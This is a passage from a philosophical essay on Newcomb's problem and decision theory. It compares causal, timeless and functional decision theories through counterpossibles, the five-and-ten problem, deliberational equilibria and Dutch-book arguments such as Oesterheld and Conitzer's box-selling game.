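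She has a fairly good answer, which is that she doesn't need to imagine it. Somebody had to evaluate both options to reach the conclusion, and whoever did so didn't yet know it. Once she has the result she can act on it, just as someone who remembers a product doesn't need to multiply again. But she can't check the reasoning from scratch without supposing something she can see is contradictory. Bob never went through a stage of not knowing, because he could rule out the mismatch from the start.

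Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi both held that an agent who is still deciding what to do should not assign probabilities to her own options. People often sum up Levi's view in the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. The reasoning is that if she were already certain what she would do, the alternatives would not be open to her and she would have nothing left to decide.

This would protect the timeless agent's ignorance, but it fits badly with the game. When the Predictor runs an exact copy, the probability that the box is full is the probability that she will one-box, so forbidding her to assign the second also forbids the first. Bob would lose his *q* and therefore his judgement that the opaque box is almost certainly empty, though he would keep the dominance argument, which works for every *q*. Yudkowsky could no longer let the agent assign 60 per cent from the inside. An agent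 who knows a proof would also still know it under a ban on probabilities. And people do seem to predict their own choices all the time, which is one reason why causal theorists such as James Joyce have resisted Levi's view. Bob needed such a prediction to turn down the losing side bet.

### Drescher's seven actions

The AI researcher Gary Drescher devised an example in which self-knowledge does obvious harm. Yudkowsky answers it in an online essay, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. An agent can choose any of the actions A1 to An, and each is worth its own number. Say there are seven. The agent looks at A7 and correctly values it at 7. Then she turns to A6:

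1. Suppose that I choose A6.
2. I always choose an action that is worth at least as much as any other.
3. A7 is worth 7.
4. So A6 must be worth at least 7.

Each step follows, and steps 2 and 3 are things she knows. But A6 is worth 6.

If she had a brief bout of amnesia and somebody trustworthy told her that she had chosen A6, she would be right to infer that she had found something good about it. Her mistake is drawing this inference while she is still comparing her options. Yudkowsky's essay blocks the inference with surgery. The values of the actions determine the output of her computation, and the output determines what happens next. She evaluates A6 by cutting the link from the values to the output, setting the output to "A6", and following only the consequences. This prevents her from reasoning backwards from her choice to what A6 is worth, so its value stays at 6.

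In the copied game this step was invisible, because no arrow led into the output node and nothing needed cutting. Here it matters, and it makes the timeless agent look rather like Bob:

| | Link the agent cuts | What the imagined world contains |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | from the output of C to his act | an act that is not what C outputs |
| Timeless agent | from the inputs of her computation to its output | an output that is not what those inputs determine |

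She imagines choosing A6 while knowing that she maximises value and that A7 is worth more. She can derive a contradiction from this in three lines, without finishing a long calculation, and she avoids it only by declining to reason back up the link she has cut. If that is allowed, Bob may decline to reason back from his act to the copy's. Her cut is in one way stranger than his, because a fault or outside interference could produce the world Bob imagines, but nothing could make a calculation have a different answer.

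Yudkowsky writes that he would have to give up the ad hoc arrow in his model from the agent's computation to an imperfect prediction if someone showed that it led to "visualizing a knowably inconsistent world". Drescher's example comes close to showing this for a neighbouring part of the model, the surgery on the output. A defender can say that cutting a link means setting aside what we would otherwise have inferred from it. That seems right to me as a description of what surgery is for, but causal theorists have given the same defence from the start.

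Drescher accepted that the timeless rule gives the correct value for A6. In his reply beneath the essay, he said he had only wanted to illustrate that anyone who reasons about unchosen acts has to specify what to hold fixed, and that different specifications give different kinds of "if". Wei Dai, who had proposed a related theory, described a method that needs no graph. He treats the world as a program that at some point calls the agent's own program. To evaluate A6, he replaces that call with the instruction "return A6", without having to explain why the agent would have returned it. He then runs the rest of the program and reads off the result, which is 6.

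Yudkowsky agreed that this would work for an agent who could run all of reality except herself as a computer program. He doubted that a real agent can be separated so cleanly from the rest of reality, because the transistors she thinks with pull gravitationally on everything else, and she can't compute all their states before she has finished computing.

### Evaluating what an algorithm does not do

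All of these methods rely on conditionals about what would follow if a calculation had a different result. These conditionals are counterpossibles, like the one about Hobbes squaring the circle, and an agent can't easily do without them.

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein imagine a deterministic program inside a deterministic world. The program will take exactly one action, and they ask how anyone could define the best action available to it when no other action can happen. Their longer paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), goes through the standard answers.

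One option is to condition on the action, as the evidential rule does. But a reasoner with a complete description of the program gives probability zero to every action it will not take, so he cannot condition on those actions. If he pretends to be slightly uncertain, he may consider the wrong cases. Suppose the program takes the best action only when a cosmic ray hits it. Given that it takes the best action, it has been damaged and ought to pay to have itself reset, so the best action looks expensive.

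Another answer is to change only the physical act, as the causal rule does, but this breaks the match between the program and any copies of it. The remaining option is to change the algorithm's output and everything that depends on it, which is a counterpossible.

Some counterpossibles seem clear enough. Most computer scientists believe that there are problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. If this were false, much of the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. Soares and Fallenstein think this conditional would still seem right after someone proved its "if" clause impossible. They tried two formal methods for telling good counterpossibles from bad ones, but they know of none that would work in a decision theory.

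### A graph with a node for the algorithm

The graph they tried is essentially Yudkowsky's. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, one node represents the algorithm and determines both players' moves. If each player gets 2 when both cooperate and 1 when both refuse, setting the node to "cooperate" gives each player 2 instead of 1, so the program cooperates.

Such a graph is hard to get. In the game with the copy, we are given that both machines run C, so we draw the node ourselves. A general method would have to start from a description of atoms and work out which parts of the world run the same algorithm, even when a copy is written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. This is close to MacAskill's worry about whether there is any fact of the matter.

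Finding perfect copies would not be enough either, because imperfect copies matter too. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent who does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. A lone refuser gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing, so cooperating is worth 0.8 · 2 = 1.6 and refusing is worth 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 3 = 1.4. For the model to produce these values, someone has to know to draw an arrow with a strength of 80 per cent.

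Their other, harder obstacle is that we need to know how changing one algorithm's output would change the outputs of others. This is obvious for an algorithm that copies the agent's answer, but not at all obvious for one that happens to reason in a similar way without ever referring to the agent. Pearl's rules let us work out how a change to one variable affects others once we have drawn the causal arrows between them. Nobody has comparable rules for how changing one mathematical fact would change another.

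### Searching for proofs, and the five-and-ten problem

The alternative is to let logic find the connections. Treat the whole world, agent included, as one program, and write A for the agent's algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein define the best action by this search:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best, go through the actions one at a time and look for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, of "if A outputs this action, this outcome results".
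3. Return the first action for which there is such a proof.

Their example is the dilemma between identical programs, but Newcomb's problem with a copy works the same way. The search first looks for a proof that either action yields $1,001,000 and finds none, because the copy's choice always matches. It then tries $1,000,000 and finds a short proof for one-boxing. Nobody has to point out where the copy is, because the proof itself identifies it.

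No computer could run this procedure in full, since it would have to know when no proof exists. The paper offers it as a definition of the best action rather than a practical method, and admits that it is of little use when outcomes depend on chance, as there may then be nothing to prove.

A more basic failure is that, in ordinary logic, "if A outputs this action, this outcome results" is true whenever A does not output the action. Suppose the available actions are High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and that A is a trivial program that always outputs Low. We can easily prove that A does not output Med, so we can also prove that if A outputs Med, the result is 3. The same proof works for any other result. If the search tries Med before High, it returns Med as the best action. This is the problem of explosion, which Yudkowsky raised against Bob's imagined world, and it also affects the attempt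 to replace that world.

The trouble can be worse when an agent applies this kind of reasoning to itself. In what decision theorists call the five-and-ten problem, a $5 note and a $10 note lie on a table and an agent may take one. It looks for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*", and takes the note with the higher figure. Suppose it comes across a proof of this sentence:

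"If I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0."

The agent takes the five, which makes the sentence true. The first half is true because the agent got $5, and the second half is true because the agent never took the ten. The proof contains no error, but by relying on it the agent ended up with $5 less than it could have had.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that such a proof can exist. If a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the sentence about the notes. If an agent would act on a proof of S as soon as it found one, the existence of the proof makes S true. The system may be able to prove this about the agent, and if so, it can prove S. Researchers call such proofs spurious. Whether an agent finds and acts on one depends on details such as the order in which it searches.

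Soares and Fallenstein's procedure escapes the charge when it evaluates its own options, by an argument they credit to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Suppose there were a proof that the procedure won't take some action. By explosion, there would also be a proof that this action leads to the best outcome. Because the procedure looks for the best outcome first, it would either take that action, contradicting the original proof, or take another that provably leads to the best outcome. If arithmetic is consistent, the original proof does no harm either way. The five-and-ten problem differs because a spurious proof there makes the untaken option look bad rather than best, so the agent leaves that option alone and never exposes the proof as spurious.

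This makes precise the ignorance that Yudkowsky's defence relies on. Except in the harmless case where the best outcome is available anyway, there is no option the procedure can prove it won't take, because it would respond to such a proof by taking that option. But this protects only an agent of this design reasoning about itself. It doesn't help someone work out what a different algorithm should have done, as the case of the program that always outputs Low shows. The procedure also stops at the first good proof, so it selects an option without establishing what the others were worth.

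Even reliable proofs can put an agent at a disadvantage. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which a human and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human doesn't understand the program but has heard that it predicts people very well, so he writes 9. The program proves that he will write 9, so it writes 1.

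To handle chance, the authors would like to replace proofs with probabilities and calculate the expected outcome given that A outputs a certain action, but this brings back the division by zero. They ask which laws of logic would fail if an algorithm output something it does not output, and how that failure would affect everything else, but they are not sure these questions are meaningful.

### Functional decision theory and Schwarz's criticism

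Yudkowsky and Soares put the same idea at the centre of functional decision theory. An agent who follows the theory asks which output of her decision function would have the best results. They say that two physical systems that compute the same function both "subjunctively depend" on it, in a sense that is neither causal nor merely statistical.

Their Predictor is right 99 per cent of the time because it has an accurate model of the agent, so if her decision procedure had given a different output, the prediction would have been different too. The expected payoff is then $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. They contrast this with a case in which a lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. The lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so the agent holds her chance of cancer fixed and smokes. Functional decision theory therefore recommends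 both one-boxing and smoking, whereas Gibbard and Harper had argued that a consistent agent must either one-box and refrain from smoking, or two-box and smoke.

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He reports that Yudkowsky and Soares insist on supposing a mathematical falsehood but do not explain how to compute probabilities under that supposition, which they identify as the main open question for their theory. He doubts that the question has an answer, for several reasons.

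Mathematicians do reason from impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction, and they accept whatever follows. A proof that there is no largest prime, for example, can begin by supposing that there is one. If the functional agent reasons this way, she must accept every conclusion about what would have happened had her function output "two-box", including that the opaque box would have been empty, that it would have held a million, and even that it would have held a round square.

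Schwarz also argues that the functional agent's imagined probabilities would not be probabilities at all. She must remain certain of elementary arithmetic, or she couldn't work anything out. But elementary arithmetic implies that her function does not have the output she is supposing. So she would be certain of some premises and certain that what they imply is false, which no coherent set of probabilities allows. This is very nearly Yudkowsky's charge against Bob, applied to her. She can reply that she doesn't know what her function outputs, but Schwarz's objection depends only on what her premises imply, whether or not she knows it.

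Schwarz's remaining worry is that the functional agent has to suppose something about a function wherever and whenever anyone computes it, while Bob supposes something about only one act at 8AM. Schwarz thinks we have no good account of how to make the broader kind of supposition, even when what is supposed is possible. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. Had the theory recommended against children, he would probably not have been born, so it recommends that he have them. A causal agent with the same father also exists, but he stays childless and is happier.

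Defenders can question whether father and son face the same problem with the same inputs. If father and son do, the case has the same structure as the game with the copy, and anyone who one-boxes in that game because the copy's choice changes with hers will find it awkward to refuse to reason the same way here.

Schwarz questions why the agent must suppose something impossible. She could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, which is possible because there could be such agents. This works surprisingly well for the game with the copy. If her state at 7AM had been one that leads to two-boxing, the copy would have two-boxed, the box would be empty, and she would get $1,000. If it had been one that leads to one-boxing, she would get $1,000,000. These are the timeless agent's figures, but she reaches them without supposing a mismatch, a hardware fault or different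 mathematics. The same approach also leads to the right choice about gum, provided that she supposes a different disposition and holds her genes fixed.

Schwarz's supposition would not give Yudkowsky and Soares everything they want, because it depends on the Predictor having copied the agent's state, so that a change in the state reaches both of them. Two strangers might run the same computation without sharing any relevant past, like calculators from unrelated factories. If one of them supposes that she has a different disposition, the other's stays the same, and she will refuse to cooperate with him. To make both change together, she has to suppose that the computation itself came out differently. Bob's case involves no such stranger. He would instead object that Schwarz's supposition changes his state at 7AM, which nothing he does at 8AM can affect.

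## What the argument shows about the coherence of causal decision theory

The difficulties of the rival models do not justify Bob's reasoning. He still rejects one-boxing because of what happens in a world he can show to be contradictory. Whether this makes causal decision theory incoherent depends on what "incoherent" means. It could mean that Bob believes a contradiction, that his probabilities violate the axioms, that his predictions fail when he tests them, or that his choices lose him money, either for certain or on average.

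### What Bob believes and what he supposes

Bob is 99 per cent sure that he and the copy both two-box, gives the other 1 per cent to their both one-boxing, and gives a mismatch no probability. These beliefs are consistent. The contradiction appears only when he holds the copy's choice fixed and supposes that he one-boxes, and people can suppose a contradiction without believing it.

He also accepts two conditionals that sound incompatible: "if I take one box, it is full" and "if I took one box, it would almost certainly be empty". They differ in the same way as the two sentences about Oswald, so he can accept both.

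It is harder to show that his probabilities are coherent. The axioms require that no probability is negative, that a certainty has probability 1, and that the probabilities of incompatible claims add up. Given that Bob one-boxes, the box is full with probability 1 and empty with probability 0. Under do(one-box), these probabilities are 0.01 and 0.99. Each pair satisfies the axioms, which don't require the two pairs to match.

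Bob's probabilities become inconsistent if he adds everything he knows about the hardware to the second pair. Suppose that, under do(one-box), he stays certain that he and the copy each do what C outputs. Since he is certain to one-box, C must output "one-box", and so the probability that the copy one-boxed is 1. But his calculation gives a probability of 0.01. Schwarz made nearly the same objection to functional decision theory.

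Bob can keep to the axioms by dropping the assumption about the hardware when he supposes that he one-boxes. Under do(one-box), he must then give a probability of 0.99 to his act not being what C outputs, although his actual probability for such a fault is zero. So the causal rule breaks no axiom here, but only if Bob accepts the reply that a fault occurs in the world he imagines.

### One graph for strangers and another for himself

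Yudkowsky complains that Bob uses one graph for strangers and another for himself, which amounts to a charge of special pleading. He suggests that switching graphs this way violates scientific method.

The complaint is part of a wider one about interventions. A doctor who assigns treatments by coin toss is outside the graph of her patients, so it makes sense for her to set a variable in it. But a graph of the whole universe would include every experimenter, so nobody could intervene from outside, and the graph would yield only one prediction, which is what actually happens. Yudkowsky prefers to represent an agent as a continuous part of the world, and he suggests that an anvil dropped on someone's head would show that the person is not separate from it.

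Special pleading means exempting oneself from a standard that one applies to others, and Bob doesn't do this. He can ask either of two questions about either person:

| Question | A stranger whom the Predictor expected to two-box | Bob, whom the Predictor expected to two-box |
|---|---|---|
| What is in the box, if all we learn is that he took one box? | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| What would he have got if his act had been different and the box the same? | $0 | $0 |

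If a reliable witness told Bob that he was about to one-box, Bob would expect to find the million, as he would expect any other one-boxer to. If a stranger two-boxed, Bob would say the stranger was right to take the extra $1,000. Huttegger (2023) describes the general position in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, which is that the two theories agree on what an agent should believe, including that an act can be evidence about the world, and disagree only on how to evaluate acts.

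Yudkowsky would reject this division. He argues that evidential and causal theorists multiply the same utilities by different probabilities, so their dispute is "purely over probability assignments", not taste. If two people with the same evidence give different probabilities to the same claim, at least one has probably made a mistake.

But P(full | one-box) and P(full | do(one-box)) are different quantities, and Bob holds both at once. Similarly, P(rain | wet) can differ from P(rain | do(wet)) without either being wrong. The remaining dispute is over which kind of probability should guide a choice, and an agent can answer that question badly without being inconsistent.

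### Trying the other option once

A theory could be free of contradiction and still make false predictions. Yudkowsky claims that only the timeless agent can test her predictions in the obvious way, by trying another option and seeing what happens. If Bob one-boxes once out of curiosity, he finds the million, although he valued one-boxing at almost nothing while he was rejecting it.

An evidential agent fails a similar test with the chewing gum. Suppose throat abscesses are merely uncomfortable and each day brings an independent chance of getting one. An evidential agent without the gene avoids gum because people who chew it get many abscesses. If somebody persuaded him to chew it for a few months, he would get few abscesses, because he lacks the gene and the gum protects him. The high rate he used when he decided against gum was the rate for carriers. A timeless agent would have expected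 the low rate from the start.

Yet Yudkowsky also holds that all three theories are unfalsifiable, since each correctly predicts the result of the act an agent performs and they differ only in their predictions about the acts the agent does not perform.

These claims are consistent because trying one-boxing changes which act Bob leaves unperformed. He assigns one-boxing a low value when he is going to reject it. Once he decides to try it, he raises that value to $1,000,000 before he opens the box, so he never makes a false prediction. The timeless agent has nothing to revise, because she assigns an act the same value whether or not she is about to perform it.

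A causal agent's prediction can fail outright in one way, if he misjudges his own behaviour. If he relies on the Predictor's past record and puts the chance of a full box at 0.63, he predicts that two-boxing, the act he performs, has a 63 per cent chance of paying $1,001,000. Each empty box he finds counts against that prediction by a factor of 1/0.37, or about 2.7, and ten in a row count against it by more than 20,000 to one.

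The trial shows that P(full | do(one-box)) is the wrong figure for planning an experiment in which Bob one-boxes on purpose. Bob knows this, and he can use P(full | one-box) to predict the million instead. Timeless figures have the advantage of serving both for planning experiments and for making choices, but an agent who keeps a separate figure for each purpose can predict everything that an agent who uses timeless figures can.

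### A bet that the box is full

Decision theorists often test for incoherence by checking whether an agent is vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that he finds acceptable individually but that together lose him money whatever happens. Many philosophers take this vulnerability as a sign that something is wrong with the agent's probabilities or with his rule for choosing.

Newcomb's problem doesn't make Bob lose money. He leaves with $1,000 that he didn't have before, and because he expects the opaque box to be empty, he would never pay more than $1,000 to play. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) say this is why it is hard to turn the problem into a case where a causal decision theorist voluntarily loses money.

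Yudkowsky's third button comes closer, since it adds to two-boxing the $100 bet that returns $500 if the opaque box is full. For an agent who puts that chance at 0.63, the three buttons compare like this:

| Button | Causal value | What he gets if the Predictor is right |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $630,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | $631,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes and the bet | $631,215 | $900 |

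With an exact copy and sound hardware, the Predictor is right every time, so the agent always loses the $100. He believes this too, since he assigns zero to P(full | both boxes and the bet). A moment after pressing the button, he would cancel the bet if he could, but choosing among the three buttons is a single, irrevocable decision.

All of the expected profit comes from a mismatched world, in which the copy took one box and the agent takes both. In ordinary Newcomb problems, a causal theorist who knows his own habits considers such a mismatch only when evaluating the option he rejects, so it does not make him give up anything he would have accepted. In this case, he considers it when evaluating the option he chooses, and he pays $100 for that option.

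A causal theorist can object to the figure of 0.63. If the agent is sure that the Predictor is right, a 63 per cent chance of a full box commits him to a 63 per cent chance that he will one-box. An agent who knows that he follows the causal rule should not believe that about himself.

### Deliberation that takes account of its own direction

Several causal theorists have built this self-knowledge into the theory. Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which an agent's leaning towards an act is itself evidence, and Frank Arntzenius defended a deliberational theory in 2008. James Joyce, following Skyrms, requires that an agent decide only once he has taken in all the information available to him, which includes what his own deliberation tells him. As Huttegger explains, the process is a loop:

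1. The agent starts with some probability for each of his acts.
2. He uses these to work out how likely the Predictor is to have made each forecast.
3. He calculates the expected value of each act.
4. He becomes more confident that he will perform the acts that look better, and goes back to step 2.

In the simplest model, an act's probability rises at a rate proportional to its advantage. The loop stops at an equilibrium, where another round would change nothing.

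Suppose that the agent with three buttons runs this loop with the causal rule in step 3. Plain two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, so his probability of one-boxing falls towards zero. The Predictor runs an exact copy, so his probability *q* that the box is full falls with it:

| *q* | Expected profit on the bet | Mismatched weight, do(one-box) | Mismatched weight, do(two-box) |
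|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | $215 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 0.40 | $100 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | $0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | −$75 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0 | −$100 | 1 | 0 |

Below 0.2, the bet no longer looks attractive, so the agent presses the ordinary two-box button and collects $1,000, as he expects. Deliberation has led him to decline the side bet without any change to the causal rule.

The contradictory world remains after the repair. All the mismatched weight has moved to one-boxing, the option the agent rejects, so at the end of deliberation he evaluates one-boxing entirely by a world in which his copy did the opposite. The repair works because he never acts on that evaluation.

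In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz defends a theory of this type and accepts the consequence. He says he would take both boxes and get $1,000, and that if he had taken only the opaque box, he would have got nothing. He then asks whether, in that case, he would have expected a million or knowingly taken an empty box. He thinks the second answer is defensible, and that he would have concluded that the predictor had made a mistake.

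He supports this with a joking example about preferences. Suppose he enjoys discovering that he was wrong, and the pleasure is worth $2,000 to him. If one-boxing would have meant expecting a million and finding nothing, it would have been worth $2,000 and two-boxing only $1,000, so he should have one-boxed. Schwarz's predictor is "all-but-infallible", so a mistaken prediction is consistent with what he believes. If the predictor is an exact copy, a mistake is not consistent with the agent's beliefs. A Bob who one-boxes while convinced that the box is empty would also be in a state of mind that the copy never reached.

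Schwarz uses deliberation to answer a Dutch book that Ahmed published in 2014. In Ahmed's case, pressing a button costs you $1 if a reliable predictor expected you to press it, and earns you $1 if it didn't. Afterwards you may bet that the prediction was right, which pays $0.50 if it was and costs $1.50 if it wasn't. If you press and then bet, you lose $0.50 either way. Ahmed argues that the causal rule recommends doing both if you think the predictor more likely than not expected you to press.

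Schwarz answers that deliberation may change this belief. The loop has three apparent equilibria: deciding to press, worth −$0.50; deciding not to press, worth $0.50; and remaining evenly undecided, worth nothing. He favours a version of the theory that tells an agent to reach the best equilibrium, so you don't press, take the bet, and gain $0.50. A version that permits any equilibrium may still allow the sure loss, though Schwarz doubts that deciding to press is an equilibrium.

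Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey had earlier hoped that deliberation would eliminate the gap between the two kinds of probability. They argued that an agent who knows his own beliefs and desires learns nothing more from his act, so P(full | one-box) and P(full | two-box) become equal and even an evidential agent two-boxes. Skyrms showed that an evidential agent who starts out undecided may instead stop partway, at a point where he values the two acts equally. Huttegger has proposed models of deliberation that avoid this problem.

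Knowing his own attitudes, however well, doesn't seem to make Bob's act independent of the prediction when the Predictor runs an exact copy of him. P(full | one-box) is still 1 and P(full | two-box) is still 0, as long as he gives both acts some probability and trusts the hardware. Likewise, inspecting every transistor in two calculators doesn't make their screens independent.

### Buying a box from a seller who expects it

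Deliberation helps with the side bet because the agent can settle on an act that still looks best once he expects to perform it. Decision theorists call such an act ratifiable. Oesterheld and Conitzer devised an offer with no ratifiable option.

A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a risk-neutral buyer may buy one of them or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both think her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The box he buys therefore contains money only 25 per cent of the time, and his average result is 0.25 · $3 − $1 = −$0.25, a loss he could avoid by buying neither.

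The causal rule tells him to buy. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that she expected him to buy box 1 or box 2, and *p*₀ his probability that she expected him to buy neither. Then:

P(money in box 1) = *p*₀ + *p*₂

P(money in box 2) = *p*₀ + *p*₁

These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one is 0.5 or more. He can't affect yesterday's forecast, so he values buying that box at no less than 0.5 · $3 − $1 = $0.50. As soon as he pays, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

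Suppose he deliberates as Skyrms describes, and that a wrong forecast always names the other box. If he is 80 per cent inclined to buy box 1, the chance that she predicted box 1 is 0.8 · 0.75 + 0.2 · 0.25 = 0.65. Box 1 is then worth $0.05 to him and box 2 is worth $0.95, so he becomes more inclined to buy box 2. He settles at an even split, where each box seems worth $0.50, and then has to break the tie. If her forecasts are also 75 per cent accurate about how he breaks it, he still loses 25 cents on average.

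The seller can be much less accurate than this, as long as she is right more than half the time. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still calculates an expected gain of at least 5 cents, but he loses about 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that most people are at least somewhat predictable. An online program that plays rock-paper-scissors reportedly won 61 per cent more rounds than it lost, out of about 2.2 million.

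Their second version makes the loss certain. The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He knows that he will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He has lost $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. He would pay even if he followed the evidential rule on Monday, as long as he knew he would follow the causal rule on Tuesday.

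### Whether causal theorists can refuse the offer

The buyer would make money if he chose a box by tossing a coin, since the seller could only guess how it would land. But under orthodox causal decision theory, tossing a coin is never strictly better than buying whichever box looks better, so he is permitted to choose predictably. The seller can also change the terms so that she empties both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. He then prefers to choose without one, and loses money as before.

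Another response is to change how the buyer treats risk or uncertainty. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) discusses similar cases by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, in which an agent can play safe or take an unstable gamble. He shows that causal decision theory recommends the gamble only if the agent is neutral about risk. A causal theorist can therefore adopt risk aversion, or hold that it is irrational and reject the intuition that one should play safe. On the second option, the buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's game would still buy boxes.

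Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest something similar for a buyer who can't settle on exact probabilities. He considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set that is worst for it. He judges box 1 by a set on which it is probably empty, does the same for box 2, and buys neither. In Newcomb's problem he still two-boxes, because two-boxing is $1,000 better on every set. This keeps the dominance argument and avoids the loss, but gives up the usual formula for expected utility.

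A causal theorist might instead defend paying on Monday. He already accepts that a commitment to one-box is worth paying for before 7AM but not afterwards, and evidential agents change their minds too. If both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, an evidential agent would pay in advance to commit to one-boxing, but would two-box once he had seen the money. The copying explains the first change, and looking into the boxes explains the second. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her forecast on Sunday. Oesterheld and Conitzer reasonably find this inconsistency much harder to excuse.

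### How much of the loss comes from the contradiction

Abram Demski aims for a more general result in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a post that he later replaced with a revised argument. His example is Death in Damascus, in which Death has predicted whether a man will stay in the city or run, and waits for him in the right place. A causal agent is evenly divided and gives himself a 50 per cent chance of escape, whichever he does. The bookmaker then proceeds in two steps:

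1. As part of the choice, the agent may pay 1 unit for a ticket that pays 3 if he survives. On the causal rule this is worth 0.5 · 3 − 1 = 0.5, so he buys it.
2. Once he has acted, but before he learns anything else, the bookmaker offers him 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if he survives. He now goes by his ordinary probabilities, expects to die, and accepts.

The two payments of 3 cancel out, so he has lost 0.5 whether he lives or dies. He can foresee the second offer, but he would receive it whether or not he bought the ticket, so it gives him no reason to refuse the first.

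Demski concludes that an agent's causal expectations should equal its conditional ones, and that "causality" must therefore include logical connections like the one between Bob and the copy. A reply beneath the post objects that the trick is less general than it looks. Suppose an agent would take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray damaged it. If it goes right, it has probably been hit, but the causal rule leaves this out. But if a bookmaker makes the right-hand path attractive enough for the agent to choose, going right is no longer a sign of damage, so the bookmaker has nothing left to exploit.

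Demski answers with smaller bets that don't alter the choice, but he grants that the argument applies only to acts the agent has some chance of performing. The less likely the act, the less money the bookmaker can extract. In Newcomb's problem, if Bob is nearly sure to two-box, his figures differ significantly only for one-boxing, which he will almost certainly not do, so the bookmaker can get little from him. If Bob were completely certain to two-box, the bookmaker could get nothing.

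These losses don't require contradictory worlds either. The seller who is right 75 per cent of the time might base her predictions on the buyer's temperament. The buyer can then consistently imagine that she predicted wrongly, but he still loses money on average. If she runs an exact copy of him instead, he finds $3 in the box he buys only if the copy didn't buy it. His whole expected profit then comes from worlds where he and the copy choose differently, and he loses $1 every time.

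The losses and the contradiction both arise because the causal rule gives weight to outcomes that the agent's own act would be evidence against. He loses money when the weight is on an outcome of an act he performs, and there is a contradiction when his act would rule the outcome out completely. The two problems can occur separately, since Newcomb's problem with a copy involves only the contradiction and the seller who judges by temperament causes only the loss.

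*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) reaches a diagnosis close to Yudkowsky's from a different puzzle, the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake a woman once or twice depending on a coin toss and erase her memory in between. Halfers say that on waking she should give heads a probability of one half, and thirders say one third. Christopher Hitchcock had already constructed a Dutch book against causal theorists who are halfers, and the paper constructs one against those who are thirders. The paper suggests that causal decision theory fails because it lets the values of "epistemically impossible outcomes", meaning outcomes that the agent's knowledge rules out, influence a decision.

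### Wishing to have been a one-boxer

The most familiar financial complaint against two-boxers is that one-boxers end up rich. Bob may well wish at 8AM that he had been one of them at 7AM. Schwarz grants that one-boxers usually end up richer but holds that two-boxing is still rational.

In a 1999 book that Oesterheld and Conitzer cite, Joyce defends causal decision theory by arguing that a causal theorist makes the best of the situation he is in. Once the contents of the box are settled, the two-boxer takes all the money available, including $1,000 that the one-boxer gives up. On this view, Bob can envy the one-boxer's full box without thinking that he should copy the one-boxer's choice.

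The complaint does not depend on the contradiction. When the psychologist is right nine times in ten, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, and every outcome that contributes to those averages is consistent. The complaint also doesn't prove much by itself. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, observes that for almost any two theories, someone can find a case in which one does better on average than the other. He describes a series of choices in which evidential decision theory predictably does worse than causal decision theory.

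Joyce's defence is more vulnerable to Yudkowsky's argument than the complaint is. On that defence, Bob made the best of his situation because his $1,000 beats the nothing he would have got by one-boxing. Against the psychologist, one-boxing and getting nothing would be unlucky but consistent. Against an exact copy, it happens only in the mismatched world, so Bob has to accept a contradiction or suppose that his hardware slipped. If a slip is irrelevant to what he should choose, as Yudkowsky's supporters hold, then Bob can't use this comparison to show that he made the best of his situation.
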